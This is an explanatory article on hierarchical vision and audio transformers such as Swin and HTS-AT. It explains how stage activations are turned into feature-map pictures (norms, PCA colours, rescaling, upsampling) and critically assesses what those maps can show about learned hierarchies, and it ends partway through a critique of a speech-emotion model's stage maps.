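# Feature maps from the stages of hierarchical vision and audio transformers: how they are made and what they can show

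## How hierarchical transformers process images and spectrograms

A hierarchical transformer is a neural network that processes an image or a sound recording in a few stages. Each stage works on a grid of cells and holds a list of numbers for each cell. From one stage to the next, the grid becomes coarser and the lists become longer. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed a design of this kind for images, and *HTS-AT* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to sound. Such networks classify photographs or recordings and supply features to larger systems that find objects or label every pixel.

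Each stage produces an array laid out like the input, so it can be drawn as a picture. Researchers often print one picture per stage and read the row as evidence that the network moves from simple patterns, such as edges, to meaningful things, such as objects. This expectation is older than these transformers. *Hiera* (Ryali, Hu and colleagues, 2023) traces it to convolutional networks, earlier image models built from small sliding filters, which have simpler features on a fine grid in early stages and more complex features on a coarse grid later. That is a rationale for the design. To judge whether the pictures support it, readers need to know what the numbers in the arrays are and how the network computes them.

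### Tokens, channels, attention and residual connections

A transformer cuts an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers, or vector, called a token. Each token corresponds to one cell of the grid, and each layer of the network updates it.

A channel is one coordinate of the token vectors, taken across the whole grid. If every token has 96 numbers, there are 96 channels, and the seventeenth channel consists of the seventeenth number of every token. A single channel laid out on the grid forms a small greyscale picture.

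Self-attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. From each token the network computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the update of the first. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the formula

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

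where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. These are the attention weights. A model runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices.

A residual connection adds a module's input to its output, so the module only has to compute a change. *Machine Learning* (2025) likens its role to that of the gates in older recurrent networks, which keep the training signal from vanishing. A transformer block contains two modules with such connections: self-attention, and then a small two-layer network (the MLP) that treats each token separately. In Swin, a normalisation step (LN) rescales each token before it enters either module:

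$$\hat{z} = \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z' = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\hat{z})) + \hat{z}$$

Within one stage, the token that leaves a cell equals the token that entered it plus the sum of all the changes along the way.

### One image through Swin-Tiny

Swin-Tiny is the smallest of the four versions that Liu and colleagues describe. It cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which makes 56 rows of 56 patches, or 3,136 in all. Each patch holds 48 raw colour values (4 × 4 × 3), which a linear layer (multiplication by a learned matrix) turns into a token of 96 numbers.

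If all 3,136 tokens attended to one another, every head would have to compute almost ten million attention weights per block. Swin uses window attention instead. It divides the grid into blocks of 7 by 7 tokens that do not overlap, and each token attends only to the 49 tokens in its own window, itself included. For a grid of $h$ by $w$ tokens with $C$ channels and windows of side $M$, Liu and colleagues give the computational cost of the two schemes as

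$$\text{global: } 4hwC^2 + 2(hw)^2C, \qquad \text{windowed: } 4hwC^2 + 2M^2hwC$$

In the first stage, the second term falls from about 1.9 billion to about 30 million, a factor of 64, which equals the number of windows. The computation needed for window attention grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while for global attention it grows with the square of that number.

If the windows were fixed, neighbouring tokens on opposite sides of a window border could never exchange information by attention within a stage. Every second block therefore shifts the windows by half their width, rounded down to 3 tokens, so that they straddle the old borders. This leaves partial windows at the edges, so the code rolls the grid around, with rows that leave at the top reappearing at the bottom, and masks the attention between tokens that are not true neighbours. The preprint version, *Swin Transformer*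 (2021), reports that Swin-Tiny reached 81.3% accuracy with shifted windows and 80.2% without them on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. On the segmentation benchmark ADE20K, where a model has to label every pixel, its overlap score was 46.1 with shifting and 43.3 without.

Attention by itself does not account for where tokens lie. Swin adds a learned number, called a relative position bias, to each attention score. This number depends on the offset between the two tokens. Removing all position information lowered Swin's ImageNet accuracy to 80.1%.

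After two blocks, a patch merging step concatenates the four vectors in each 2 by 2 group of tokens into one vector of 384 numbers, which a linear layer reduces to 192. The result is a learned mixture of the four tokens and may not resemble their average. The grid is now 28 by 28, and the second stage begins. Two later merges each halve the sides of the grid and double the number of channels.

| Stage | Blocks | Stage output (height × width × channels) | Input pixels covered by each cell | Windows in the grid |
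|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 × 56 × 96 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 64 |
| 2 | 2 | 28 × 28 × 192 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 × 14 × 384 | 16 × 16 = 256 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 × 7 × 768 | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 1 |

The pixel counts give the size of the image square under each cell. The token in that cell can also carry information from well outside the square, because attention brings it in from other cells. In the fourth stage, one window covers the entire grid, so each of the 49 tokens attends to all 49. PyTorch's implementation, *Source code for torchvision.models.swin_transformer*, therefore skips the shift in that stage.

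Each merge cuts the number of tokens to a quarter and doubles the number of channels, so the total number of values halves each time, from 301,056 after the first stage to 37,632 after the last. The second stage's output happens to have as many values as the original image, 150,528.

Sources differ on where a stage ends. Liu and colleagues count patch merging as the first step of the next stage, PyTorch makes it a separate layer between stages, and Chen and colleagues put it at the end of a group of blocks. The stage outputs in the table are the arrays that leave the last block of each stage, before the next patch merging. Saving the array after the first merge gives a 28 by 28 grid for stage 1 instead of the 56 by 56 grid in the table.

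To classify the image, Swin normalises the 49 tokens of the last grid, averages them into a vector of 768 numbers, and applies a linear layer that gives one score per class.

### The plain vision transformer and other hierarchies

The plain vision transformer has no stages. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image once, typically into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and kept the same grid and vector length through every layer. A 224 by 224 image then gives 14 by 14 tokens, each with 768 channels in all 12 blocks of the Base version. Every token attends to all the others in every block. Pictures of the features at different depths therefore share one grid, whereas Swin's grid gets coarser in later stages, which accounts for some of the difference between its early and late pictures.

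Dosovitskiy and colleagues also add a class token (often written CLS), which does not correspond to any patch. It collects information from the patches through attention, and after the last block the classifier uses only this token. Swin has no class token and instead averages the last grid, which gives all 49 final cells equal weight in the prediction. *Swin Transformer* reports that averaging was as accurate as using a class token in its experiments.

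Other hierarchical models produce similar grids in different ways. *Pyramid Vision Transformer* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) begins each stage by cutting the previous stage's output into patches and projecting each patch to a new vector. It reduces the computation needed for attention over the whole grid by shrinking the set of keys and values. Hiera (Ryali and colleagues) uses standard transformer blocks and restricts attention to local regions in the first two stages only. Between stages, it doubles the channels and halves the grid's height and width with max pooling, which keeps the largest of four neighbouring values.

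### From sound to a grid of tokens

A recording is a one-dimensional series of air-pressure readings, but hierarchical audio transformers take a two-dimensional array as input. Software therefore cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and measures how much energy each slice has at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A mel spectrogram sums the energy within frequency bands spaced along the mel scale, which roughly matches how people hear pitch. Listeners judge equal steps on this scale to be equal steps in pitch. Above about 500 hertz, those steps cover wider and wider ranges of frequency, so the bands are narrow for low sounds and broad for high ones.

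*AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) applies a plain vision transformer to spectrograms. It uses 128 mel bands and 25-millisecond slices that start every 10 milliseconds, so ten seconds of sound become an array of about 128 by 1,000. The model cuts this array into 16 by 16 patches that overlap by 6 in both directions, giving 12 rows of roughly 100 tokens, and adds a class token. For ten seconds of sound, the paper's formula gives 1,188 patches, its text 1,200 and one of its tables 1,212. The last figure fits a clip padded to 1,024 slices. Because of the overlap, neighbouring tokens share part of their input, whereas Swin's patches do not overlap.

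HTS-AT is the hierarchical counterpart of AST. Chen and colleagues use 64 mel bands and pad a ten-second clip to 1,024 time slices. Each non-overlapping 4-by-4 patch covers 40 milliseconds and four bands. The model folds the long, narrow spectrogram into a square, then passes its 4,096 tokens through four groups of 2, 2, 6 and 2 Swin blocks, with 8-by-8 attention windows. The last group works on 64 tokens of 768 channels. The design was meant to reduce model size and training time. HTS-AT has 31 million parameters, while AST has 87 million. The researchers estimate that training takes about 80 GPU-hours, compared with 600 for AST, though on different GPUs.

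### Stage maps, attention maps and attribution maps

People often confuse three kinds of picture, which can look much the same once someone has laid them in colour over the input.

A stage map shows activations, the numbers in a stage's output. Drawing one from the third stage of Swin-Tiny involves reducing the 384 numbers in each cell to a single brightness or a colour, then enlarging the resulting 14 by 14 picture. The calculation does not use a class, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, a given method produces one map per stage, regardless of which animal the network predicts.

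For a chosen block, head and query token, an attention map shows how much weight each other token's value gets in the query token's update. In a plain vision transformer, the class token is a convenient query because it has one weight for every image patch. Swin has no class token, and a query in its first stage has only 49 weights, all within a 28 by 28 pixel square. Attention weights also don't reflect the size or content of the values they multiply, so a token with a large weight but a tiny value contributes little to the update.

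An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is meant to show how much each region of the input contributed to a particular prediction. A simple way to make one for the prediction "dog" is to cover a region of the image with grey, run the network again, record how far the "dog" score falls, and repeat this across the image. A map for "cat" made from the same photograph will generally look different.

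Swin's final step makes clear why a stage map cannot stand in for an attribution map. Write $x_i$ for the normalised token in cell $i$ of the last grid, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ for the weights and the constant that the linear layer has learned for class $c$. The class score is

$$s_c = b_c + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} w_c \cdot x_i$$

Cell $i$ contributes $w_c \cdot x_i / 49$ to the score. A stage map does not include $w_c$, so a cell can be bright because of large values in channels that $w_c$ weights near zero, and such a cell adds almost nothing to the score. Even the exact contribution of a final cell comes from a token that has already mixed in information from other parts of the image.

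HTS-AT also produces what Chen and colleagues call an event presence map, which readers could mistake for a stage map. A last convolutional layer turns the final tokens into a value for each sound class at each time step, and the model averages these values over time to score each class. Each value in the map belongs to a named class, such as speech or a dog's bark, and the map has no frequency axis.

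### Linear probes

Viewers must judge all of these pictures by eye. Researchers who want a number often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests what a linear rule can read from a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method. Researchers run labelled examples through a trained network, save the activations at a chosen layer, fit the classifier to the labels without altering the network, and measure its accuracy on new examples. For the second stage of Swin-Tiny, one could average the 784 tokens into a vector of 192 numbers and learn a weighted sum of them for each class.

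The label can be any property the researcher chooses beforehand. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the technique in language research, where the property is usually linguistic. *LPASS* (2025) describes probes placed after each layer of a language model to predict something as simple as the number of lines in a piece of code. A simple classifier is preferable because, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out, a larger one may learn the task by itself, and a high score would then partly reflect the classifier's own learning.

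A high probe score shows that a linear rule can extract the information from the features, but not whether the network's later layers use it. Stages are also harder to compare in hierarchical models because their feature vectors differ in length. After averaging, a probe receives 96 numbers from Swin-Tiny's first stage and 768 from its last, so part of any gain with depth may come from the longer vector.

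## How a stage's activations are turned into a picture

Drawing a stage map means discarding most of the numbers in the stage output, and different choices about what to discard can produce very different pictures of the same array. The usual procedure has eight steps:

1. Run the input through the network and save the stage output.
2. Decide whether to read the tokens before or after layer normalisation, and before or after patch merging.
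3. Put the tokens back on their grid.
4. Reduce the channels to one or three numbers per cell.
5. Rescale those numbers to the range that a screen can show.
6. Choose a colour scale.
7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the input.
8. Lay the result over the input, if desired.

### Saving the stage output

Programmers usually save the output with a forward hook, a small function that copies what a layer produces while the network runs. PyTorch's Swin-Tiny stores its layers in a list indexed from zero, with the four stages at 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the patch merging layers at 2, 4 and 6. An index that is one too low is easy to miss because it gives an array of the right shape, but one that has not yet passed through the stage's blocks. The network also has to be in evaluation mode. In training mode, the changes made by some blocks are skipped at random, with a probability that rises to 20% in the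 last block, so two runs on the same photograph would give different maps.

PyTorch's version keeps the tokens on their grid throughout. Other implementations store them as a list, so the program has to arrange the third stage's 196 tokens into 14 rows of 14. For a plain vision transformer, the program first removes the class token.

Layer normalisation has a large effect on some maps. For a token $x$ with $C$ channels, it computes

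$$\text{LN}(x)_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_k-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_k$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the token's own values, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ are a scale and a shift learned for each channel. Before the learned scale and shift, every token has a mean of 0 and a length of almost exactly $\sqrt{C}$, unless its values are nearly all equal. A map of either quantity would be close to uniform grey. The learned numbers bring back some variation, but the original lengths are gone. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, accordingly draw their norm maps from the tokens before the last layer normalisation.

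Swin's blocks normalise only the input to each module, so a stage's output leaves its last block unnormalised. Only the fourth stage is followed by its own layer normalisation. After the other stages, patch merging normalises each group of four tokens as one long vector. A figure that shows stage 4 after normalisation and stages 1 to 3 without it compares different quantities.

Skipping normalisation can also hide differences between cells. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a plain vision transformer that Meta trained without labels. It reports that, in the version with seven billion parameters, a few channels have exceptionally large values that stay much the same across patches and images. Removing these channels from the trained model hardly changed its performance, yet they can dominate a norm map. Suppose one channel is 100 in every cell, and the remaining channels have a combined norm of 10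 in one cell and 20 in another. The two cells' norms are then 100.5 and 102.0, so a twofold difference has shrunk to 1.5%. For the last layer, the paper recommends using the features after the final layer normalisation, whose learned scales shrink these channels. Those scales may not suit earlier layers, where the paper instead suggests rescaling each channel across many tokens or using principal components. Swin may not have such channels, but plotting the average size of each channel would show whether it does.

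Some published pictures show activations from inside a block instead of its output. *Training-free Cross-domain Few-shot Segmentation via Robust Semantic Representation and Matching* (2026) prints two rows for the blocks of DINOv3. One is from the attention module alone and shows only the change that attention makes, and the other is from the sum after the residual connection. For vision transformers, *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) shows the attention keys, citing earlier work in which keys gave less noisy pictures than queries.

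### Reducing the channels to one number

Write $x_{ik}$ for the value of channel $k$ in cell $i$, and $m_i$ for the brightness of that cell before rescaling. Three common reductions are

$$\text{one channel: } m_i=x_{ik}, \qquad \text{mean: } m_i=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}x_{ik}, \qquad \text{L2 norm: } m_i=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{C}x_{ik}^2}$$

A picture of a single channel leaves out all the others. The third stage of Swin-Tiny has 384 channels and can produce 384 different pictures, so a reader who sees one needs to know how the author picked it. The mean uses every channel but lets positive and negative values cancel. The norm prevents this by squaring the values before summing them, but that discards their signs and the pattern across channels, so two tokens with different contents get the same brightness if their vectors are equally long.

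Four cells with three channels each are enough to show the disagreement. The last column gives each cell's score on the first principal component, which the section on colours below explains.

| Cell | Vector | Channel 1 | Mean | L2 norm | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 4.24 | −3.30 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 4) | 0 | 1.33 | 4 | 2.49 |
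| 4 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

Cell 1 is the brightest in the norm map but ties with the empty cell 4 for darkest in the mean map. Cell 3 is the brightest in the mean map but black in the picture of channel 1. All three pictures correctly show the same array, so the reader can't tell what "bright" means without knowing the reduction.

### Concepts as directions across channels

Single-channel pictures also depend on the axes in which the network happens to express its vectors. Take the first two channels of the example, $a$ and $b$, and replace them with $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. This rotates the two axes by 45 degrees and preserves every length and angle. Channel 1 used to read 3, 1, 0, 0 across the four cells and now reads 4.24, 0, 0, 0, so cell 2 turns black. The mean map changes as well: cell 1 rises from 0 to 1.41 and becomes the brightest. The norm map stays exactly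 the same, because any rotation matrix $R$ satisfies

$$\lVert Rx\rVert^2 = x^T R^T R\,x = x^T x = \lVert x\rVert^2$$

If each token's feature vector $x$ is rotated to $Rx$, a linear layer with weights $W$ can make the same predictions by using $WR^T$ instead, since $Wx=(WR^T)(Rx)$. The pictures of single channels still look different after the rotation. In a trained transformer, the channels can't be rotated entirely freely, partly because layer normalisation gives each channel its own scale. An individual channel can therefore have a recognisable role, but this isn't guaranteed.

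A network can store a concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of values across many channels. The dot product $u\cdot x_i$ measures how strongly the concept is present in cell $i$, where $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction. In the example, the direction $u=(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives 4.24 in cell 1 and 0 everywhere else. The map of channel 1 is also bright in cell 2, and the norm map is almost as bright in cell 3 as in cell 1, so neither map isolates the concept.

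With more channels, the concept can disappear from both. Suppose that $u$ has 384 entries, half of them +0.051 and half −0.051, and that adding the concept to a token moves it 10 units along $u$. Each channel changes by only 0.51, which is easy to miss if the channel usually varies by several units. The mean does not change at all. If the original token has a norm of 50 and is perpendicular to $u$, its norm rises by 2%, to 50.99. Yet its dot product with $u$ goes from 0 to 10, which a linear probe could easily detect.

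Measurements of position information in image transformers show both patterns. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) used 100 microscope images of uniform materials, which have no natural top, bottom or centre. For each image, they fitted linear probes on about 2.5% of the patches to predict simple gradients, such as a ramp from left to right, and tested them on the other patches. Probes that used all the channels of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, explained at least 80% of the variation. Some single channels were almost pure ramps whatever the image contained, so a picture of one of these channels would show position. In the early layers of DINOv2, the position information was spread across the channels. They found much less position information in several models trained with labels or captions, and they did not test Swin.

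A map of $u\cdot x_i$ would show the concept directly, but someone has to find $u$ first, usually from labelled examples. A single-channel picture or a norm map needs no labels, but it gives no way to choose $u$.

### Principal components as colours

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses directions from the data. It subtracts the average token $\bar{x}$, finds the direction $v_1$ along which the tokens vary most, then the direction $v_2$ with the most remaining variation at right angles to $v_1$, and so on. The score of cell $i$ on component $j$ is

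$$z_{ij}=(x_i-\bar{x})\cdot v_j$$

The usual picture shows the first three scores as red, green and blue. In the simple version that *SINDER* (2024) describes, the program fits the components to the tokens of one image and scales each component's scores to 0–255. The picture discards the average token and all variation outside the three directions, so two cells of the same colour can still differ strongly along a fourth.

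In the four-cell example, the first component accounts for 69% of the variation and puts cells 1 and 3 at opposite ends, although they have nearly the same norm. PCA does not determine the sign of $v_1$, and reversing it gives an equally valid answer in which cell 1 has the highest score instead of the lowest.

*DINOv2* (2023) applied PCA twice. It first kept only the patches with a positive score on the first component, which separated the main object from the background. It then fitted a second PCA to the remaining patches of three images from the same category and showed the first three components as colours. Matching parts of different animals or objects received matching colours, although training used no part labels. This is good evidence that the largest variation in DINOv2's features can follow object parts. If the first component in the first PCA had had the opposite sign, keeping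 the positive patches would have kept the background instead.

For DINOv3, the researchers projected the features onto three components, tried all eight combinations of signs and all six assignments of components to colours, and printed "the visually most compelling one" of the 48. The choice changes the colours and how striking the picture looks, but not the boundaries between regions. Their stronger evidence is a linear probe that labelled every patch of a scene. On ADE20K, it scored 55.9 for overlap with DINOv3's features and 49.5 with DINOv2's.

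Other papers use the same name for different methods. *Jolia* (2026), on three-dimensional CT scans, discards the first component because it mostly reflects the background, and colours the next three. *vividRGB* (2026) computes 16 components and colours either the first three or three axes of a rotated version of all 16. Both options start from the same 16-dimensional information but can produce different colours.

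PCA picks the directions with the most variance, which need not be meaningful or useful to the network. *Perception Encoder* (2025) warns that the plain three-component method "can be misleading", because a few tokens that carry information about the whole image can take up much of the three components. The researchers therefore averaged each feature map with a slightly blurred copy before applying PCA. In one picture, this revealed floor tiles that had been lost in noise, so the features already contained that information. But blurring also makes neighbouring tokens more alike, so some of the smoothness in such a picture comes from the blurring.

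### Why the colours do not carry over between stages

A row of Swin stage maps may show a dog in red at stage 2, green at stage 3 and red again at stage 4. If the author fitted PCA separately at each stage, readers can't infer anything about changes in the network from these changes in colour. Red stands for a high score on a direction in a 192-channel space at stage 2 and in a different, 768-channel space at stage 4, and the sign of each direction is arbitrary.

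The same problem arises between models. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) fits a separate PCA for each model and states that colours can be compared across images within a model but not across models. It makes the sign of each component repeatable by requiring the largest entry to be positive, but red can still mean different things in two models. *vividRGB* makes colours comparable across several conditions by using the same average and components for all of them. Swin's stages cannot share these because their tokens differ in length.

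Colours can be matched across maps after the components are computed. *VISReg* (2026) computes the correlation between each component of one model and each component of a reference model, pairs the most similar ones, and reverses signs where the correlation is negative. An author could do the same with Swin's stages after resizing the maps to a common grid. The colours would look more consistent, but the method picks the pairing that makes the maps agree most, so their agreement is weak evidence that the stages represent the same thing.

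One image gives only 49 tokens at Swin-Tiny's last stage, so after subtracting their average, PCA can find variation along at most 48 directions in the 768-dimensional space. Fitting the components to many images makes them more stable and keeps the colours consistent across images.

### Rescaling and colour scales

Min-max rescaling maps the smallest value in a picture to 0 and the largest to 1:

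$$m_i'=\frac{m_i-m_{\min}}{m_{\max}-m_{\min}}$$

If one map's values run from 0.50 to 0.51 and another's from 0 to 10, both pictures run from black to white. A cell with 0.505 in the first map and a cell with 5 in the second get the same mid-grey, and the pictures don't show that the second map's range is a thousand times as large. Printing the minimum and maximum next to each map solves this. So does a shared scale, which *DINOv3* uses to compare the norm maps of several versions of the model on the same image.

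Rescaling can also hide variation, because a few high-norm tokens can take up most of the scale. In a norm map from *SiNGER* (2025), one patch has a norm of 638, so a patch with a norm of 50 would look almost black.

Rescaling each PCA component separately removes the difference in their importance from the colours. In the four-cell example, the third component accounts for only 5% of the variation, but its blue would span the same range as the first component's red. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) divides each component's scores by their standard deviation to get $z$, then applies the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-2z})$. A cell one standard deviation above average gets a colour value of 0.88, and cells two and three standard deviations above get 0.98 and nearly 1.00. This keeps extreme cells from using up the colour range but makes them hard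 to tell apart.

Single channels and means can have negative values, so the position of zero on the colour scale matters. Channel 2 of the example has the values −3, 1, 0, 0, which min-max rescaling turns into 0, 1, 0.75, 0.75, so the empty cell 4 looks quite bright. A scale with a neutral colour at zero and a different colour on each side avoids this. Norms cannot be negative, so a scale from dark to light is enough for them. The scale should also change evenly to the eye, since a sudden change of hue looks like a boundary. For this reason, *Perception Encoder* assigns its three components to lightness, colour strength and hue instead of red, green and blue.

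### Enlargement and overlay

Enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of Swin-Tiny's last stage to 224 by 224 pixels turns 49 values into 50,176. Nearest-neighbour enlargement repeats each value, so the picture shows 49 flat squares. Bilinear enlargement computes each pixel as a weighted average of the values at up to four of the nearest cell centres, which produces smooth patches instead of squares.

The smooth version contains no more information than the squares. Suppose one cell in the middle of the grid has the value 1 and all the others 0. Nearest-neighbour enlargement produces a square 32 pixels wide. Bilinear enlargement produces a soft spot 64 pixels wide, which covers four times the area. The spot would have the same rounded outline whatever was in the photograph, even though it may seem to follow a dog's head. The effect is much weaker in the first stage, whose grid needs only a fourfold enlargement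 in each direction.

The order of averaging and taking norms also affects the picture. Halfway between cells 1 and 3 of the example, averaging the norms gives 4.12. Averaging the vectors first gives (1.5, −1.5, 2), whose norm is only 2.92, so a dark band would appear between two bright cells.

A larger input produces a finer grid in which the network computes every value. DINOv3's published pictures have 80 by 60 cells, and Baxevanakis and colleagues drew some of their maps, including those for Swin, from images of 800 by 800 pixels. At that size, a Swin with 32-pixel cells has a last grid of 25 by 25. But the larger input also changes the computation, because a window of 7 by 7 tokens no longer covers the whole grid. The map therefore does not show what the network does at its usual input size.

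An overlay mixes the coloured map with the photograph, for example at half strength each. Readers can easily mistake the photograph's sharp edges for detail in the map. The photograph also has to be the image that the network received. PyTorch's standard preparation for Swin-Tiny shrinks the shorter side to 232 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. For a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, this cuts about 42 pixels off the left and right of the shrunken image, so a map stretched over the full photograph would put most cells in the wrong place.

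### What a caption must state

A sufficient caption for a norm map could read: "The model is Swin-Tiny with PyTorch's IMAGENET1K_V1 weights, in evaluation mode. The photograph was resized to 232 pixels and cropped to 224 by 224. Each map shows the L2 norm, over all channels, of the output of a stage's last block, before patch merging and without layer normalisation. Each map is scaled to its own minimum and maximum, which are printed below it. The maps are in grey scale, with nearest-neighbour enlargement and no overlay." The caption for a single-channel picture also needs to give the channel's number and say how the author chose it.

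PCA colours require more detail:

- which tokens the author used to fit the components, including the number of images and any patches left out
- whether the program centred the tokens, rescaled the channels or blurred the features beforehand
- which components the picture shows, and how much of the variation each accounts for
- how the author chose the signs, the order of the colours and the scaling of each component

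*Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* covers most of this in four lines. The method takes one image's patch tokens after the final layer normalisation, subtracts their average, and scales the first three components to equal variance. It then matches their order and signs to those of a reference model, applies the S-shaped function, and shows every patch without a mask or an overlay. A reader with the same model and image could redraw the picture from these instructions, but not from the caption "PCA of the features" alone, which fits dozens of possible pictures.

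## Three views of what stage maps show

Researchers have taken three positions on what stage maps are evidence of. In the hierarchy view, a row of stage maps shows something the network has learned, with simple patterns in early stages and meaningful content in late ones. In the sceptical view, the maps mostly reflect the input, the architecture and the reader's expectations. In the exploratory view, a map is a source of hypotheses, which researchers must then test by other means.

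### The hierarchy view

The hierarchy view goes back to pictures of convolutional networks. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, studied an eight-layer network that they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They wanted to see which patterns excite a given channel, so they searched a separate set of photographs for the channel's nine strongest activations. They then traced each activation back to the pixels:

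1. Set all other activations in the layer to zero.
2. Undo the max pooling by putting each value back in the position where the program recorded the largest value of that region.
3. Replace negative values with zero.
4. Apply the layer's learned filters in reverse, flipped vertically and horizontally.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 down to the input gives a small picture that resembles part of the photograph. Zeiler and Fergus call the reversed network a deconvnet. In layer 2, they found channels that responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Channels in layer 3 responded to textures such as mesh, and channels in layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs. In layer 5, the pictures showed whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varying poses.

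They also ran tests that did not depend on anyone's impression of the pictures. Linear probes classified 44.8% of the object photographs in Caltech-101 correctly from layer 1 and 86.2% from layer 5. In another test, they moved a grey square across three photographs while recording the most active channel in layer 5. The channel's activity fell when the square covered the region shown in its deconvnet picture, so the picture had correctly located what the channel was responding to.

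Covering parts of a photograph with the grey square also showed that a picture of a channel's activity may not explain the prediction. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the most active channel responded to faces, but the prediction depended on a dog.

Zeiler and Fergus took one channel at a time and compared the photographs that activated it most. If nine of those photographs show dog faces, that is good evidence that the channel responds to dog faces. A stage map is made from a single photograph and usually combines all the channels, so a bright region over a dog's face could be due to the face, the fur or the contrast with the background. Papers that print a row of stage maps as proof of a hierarchy rely on a conclusion that Zeiler and Fergus reached by a different method.

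Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, applied the deconvnet to sound. They trained a five-layer network to sort songs into three genres and turned the deconvnet's output back into audio. They heard note onsets in layer 1, bass notes and harmonics in layer 2, and kick drums in layer 3. The channels in layers 4 and 5 were harder to name, and they called several of them "textures". With photographs, the deepest layers had given the most recognisable pictures. Genre may well depend on texture, so the result is compatible with a hierarchy, but the hierarchy is hard to confirm by listening or looking.

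Designers of multiscale audio transformers build the hierarchy into the architecture. In *MAST*, Ghosh, Seth and colleagues (2022) give the early stages many time steps and few channels to model speed, energy, pitch and pauses. The late stages have fewer time steps and more channels, which are meant to suit meaning and emotion. Trained from random weights, MAST averaged 71.3% over eight tasks, compared with 67.9% for the plain transformer AST. On emotion recognition, MAST scored 58.3% and AST 51.9%. The design works better as a whole, but these scores do not show which stage handles pitch and which handles emotion. Part of the gain may also come from MAST's different position encoding.

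Zhu and Omar (2023), in *Multiscale Audio Spectrogram Transformer for Efficient Audio Classification*, make a similar case for a different model with the same name. The model's grid shrinks from 8,192 tokens to 256 while its channels grow from 96 to 768. Removing the pooling that shrinks the grid lowered its score on a balanced subset of AudioSet, a collection of labelled sound clips, from 31.4 to 28.0. Its late features also separated sound classes better than AST's did, with a silhouette score (a measure of how tightly each class clusters, at most 1) of 0.527 against 0.343. But this compares the late layers of two models, and a test of the hierarchy would have to compare early and late layers of the same model.

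A general argument also supports the hierarchy view. Swin's final classifier is linear, and no linear rule applied to raw pixels could sort photographs into 1,000 classes nearly as well. The stages must therefore turn the image into features that a linear rule can sort by class. This is a strong reason to believe that the last stage's output contains information about meaning. The argument doesn't show how gradually that information builds up, or whether a picture with one brightness or colour per cell displays it.

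### Speech Swin-Transformer

In *Speech Swin-Transformer*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) present a row of stage maps as evidence of a hierarchy for emotion. Their model is a version of Swin that recognises emotions in speech. Its input is a log-mel spectrogram with 32 frequency bands and 128 time slices, covering about 1.3 seconds. On IEMOCAP, a database of English dialogues performed by actors, it identified the correct emotion out of four for 75.2% of the clips.

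The figure has five panels, presumably the spectrogram followed by one map for each of the four stages. Wang and colleagues write that stage 1 focuses on general features of the spectrogram, such as "color and shape", and that the network then gradually separates the parts with semantic information from those without it. In stages 3 and 4, they draw a red box around responses at middle and low frequencies, which they consider closely related to sadness. They add that earlier work found the same pattern for emotions with low arousal (little excitement), and conclude that their model learns hierarchical representations of emotion.

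The model's specification makes parts of this reading doubtful, beginning with colour. The input has only one channel, sound energy. The colours come from the scale the researchers chose for drawing the spectrogram and are not part of the input. "Color" may be shorthand for the amount of energy, which stage 1 could represent. In that case, the first map shows that the stage's output still resembles its input.

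The late maps also have very few rows. Wang and colleagues do not give each map's height, but readers can infer it from the shapes they state. The first stage keeps all 32 frequency bands, and each patch-merging step halves the grid along both axes.

| Stage | Frequency rows (inferred) | Mel bands covered by each row | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 96 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 192 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 384 |
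| 4 | 4 | 8 | 768 |

These are the sizes before patch merging. Wang and colleagues count merging as the last step of a stage, so if they saved the arrays after merging, the first three maps would have only 16, 8 and 4 rows. The last map has four rows, so "mid-low" can't mean much more than the lower half of the picture.

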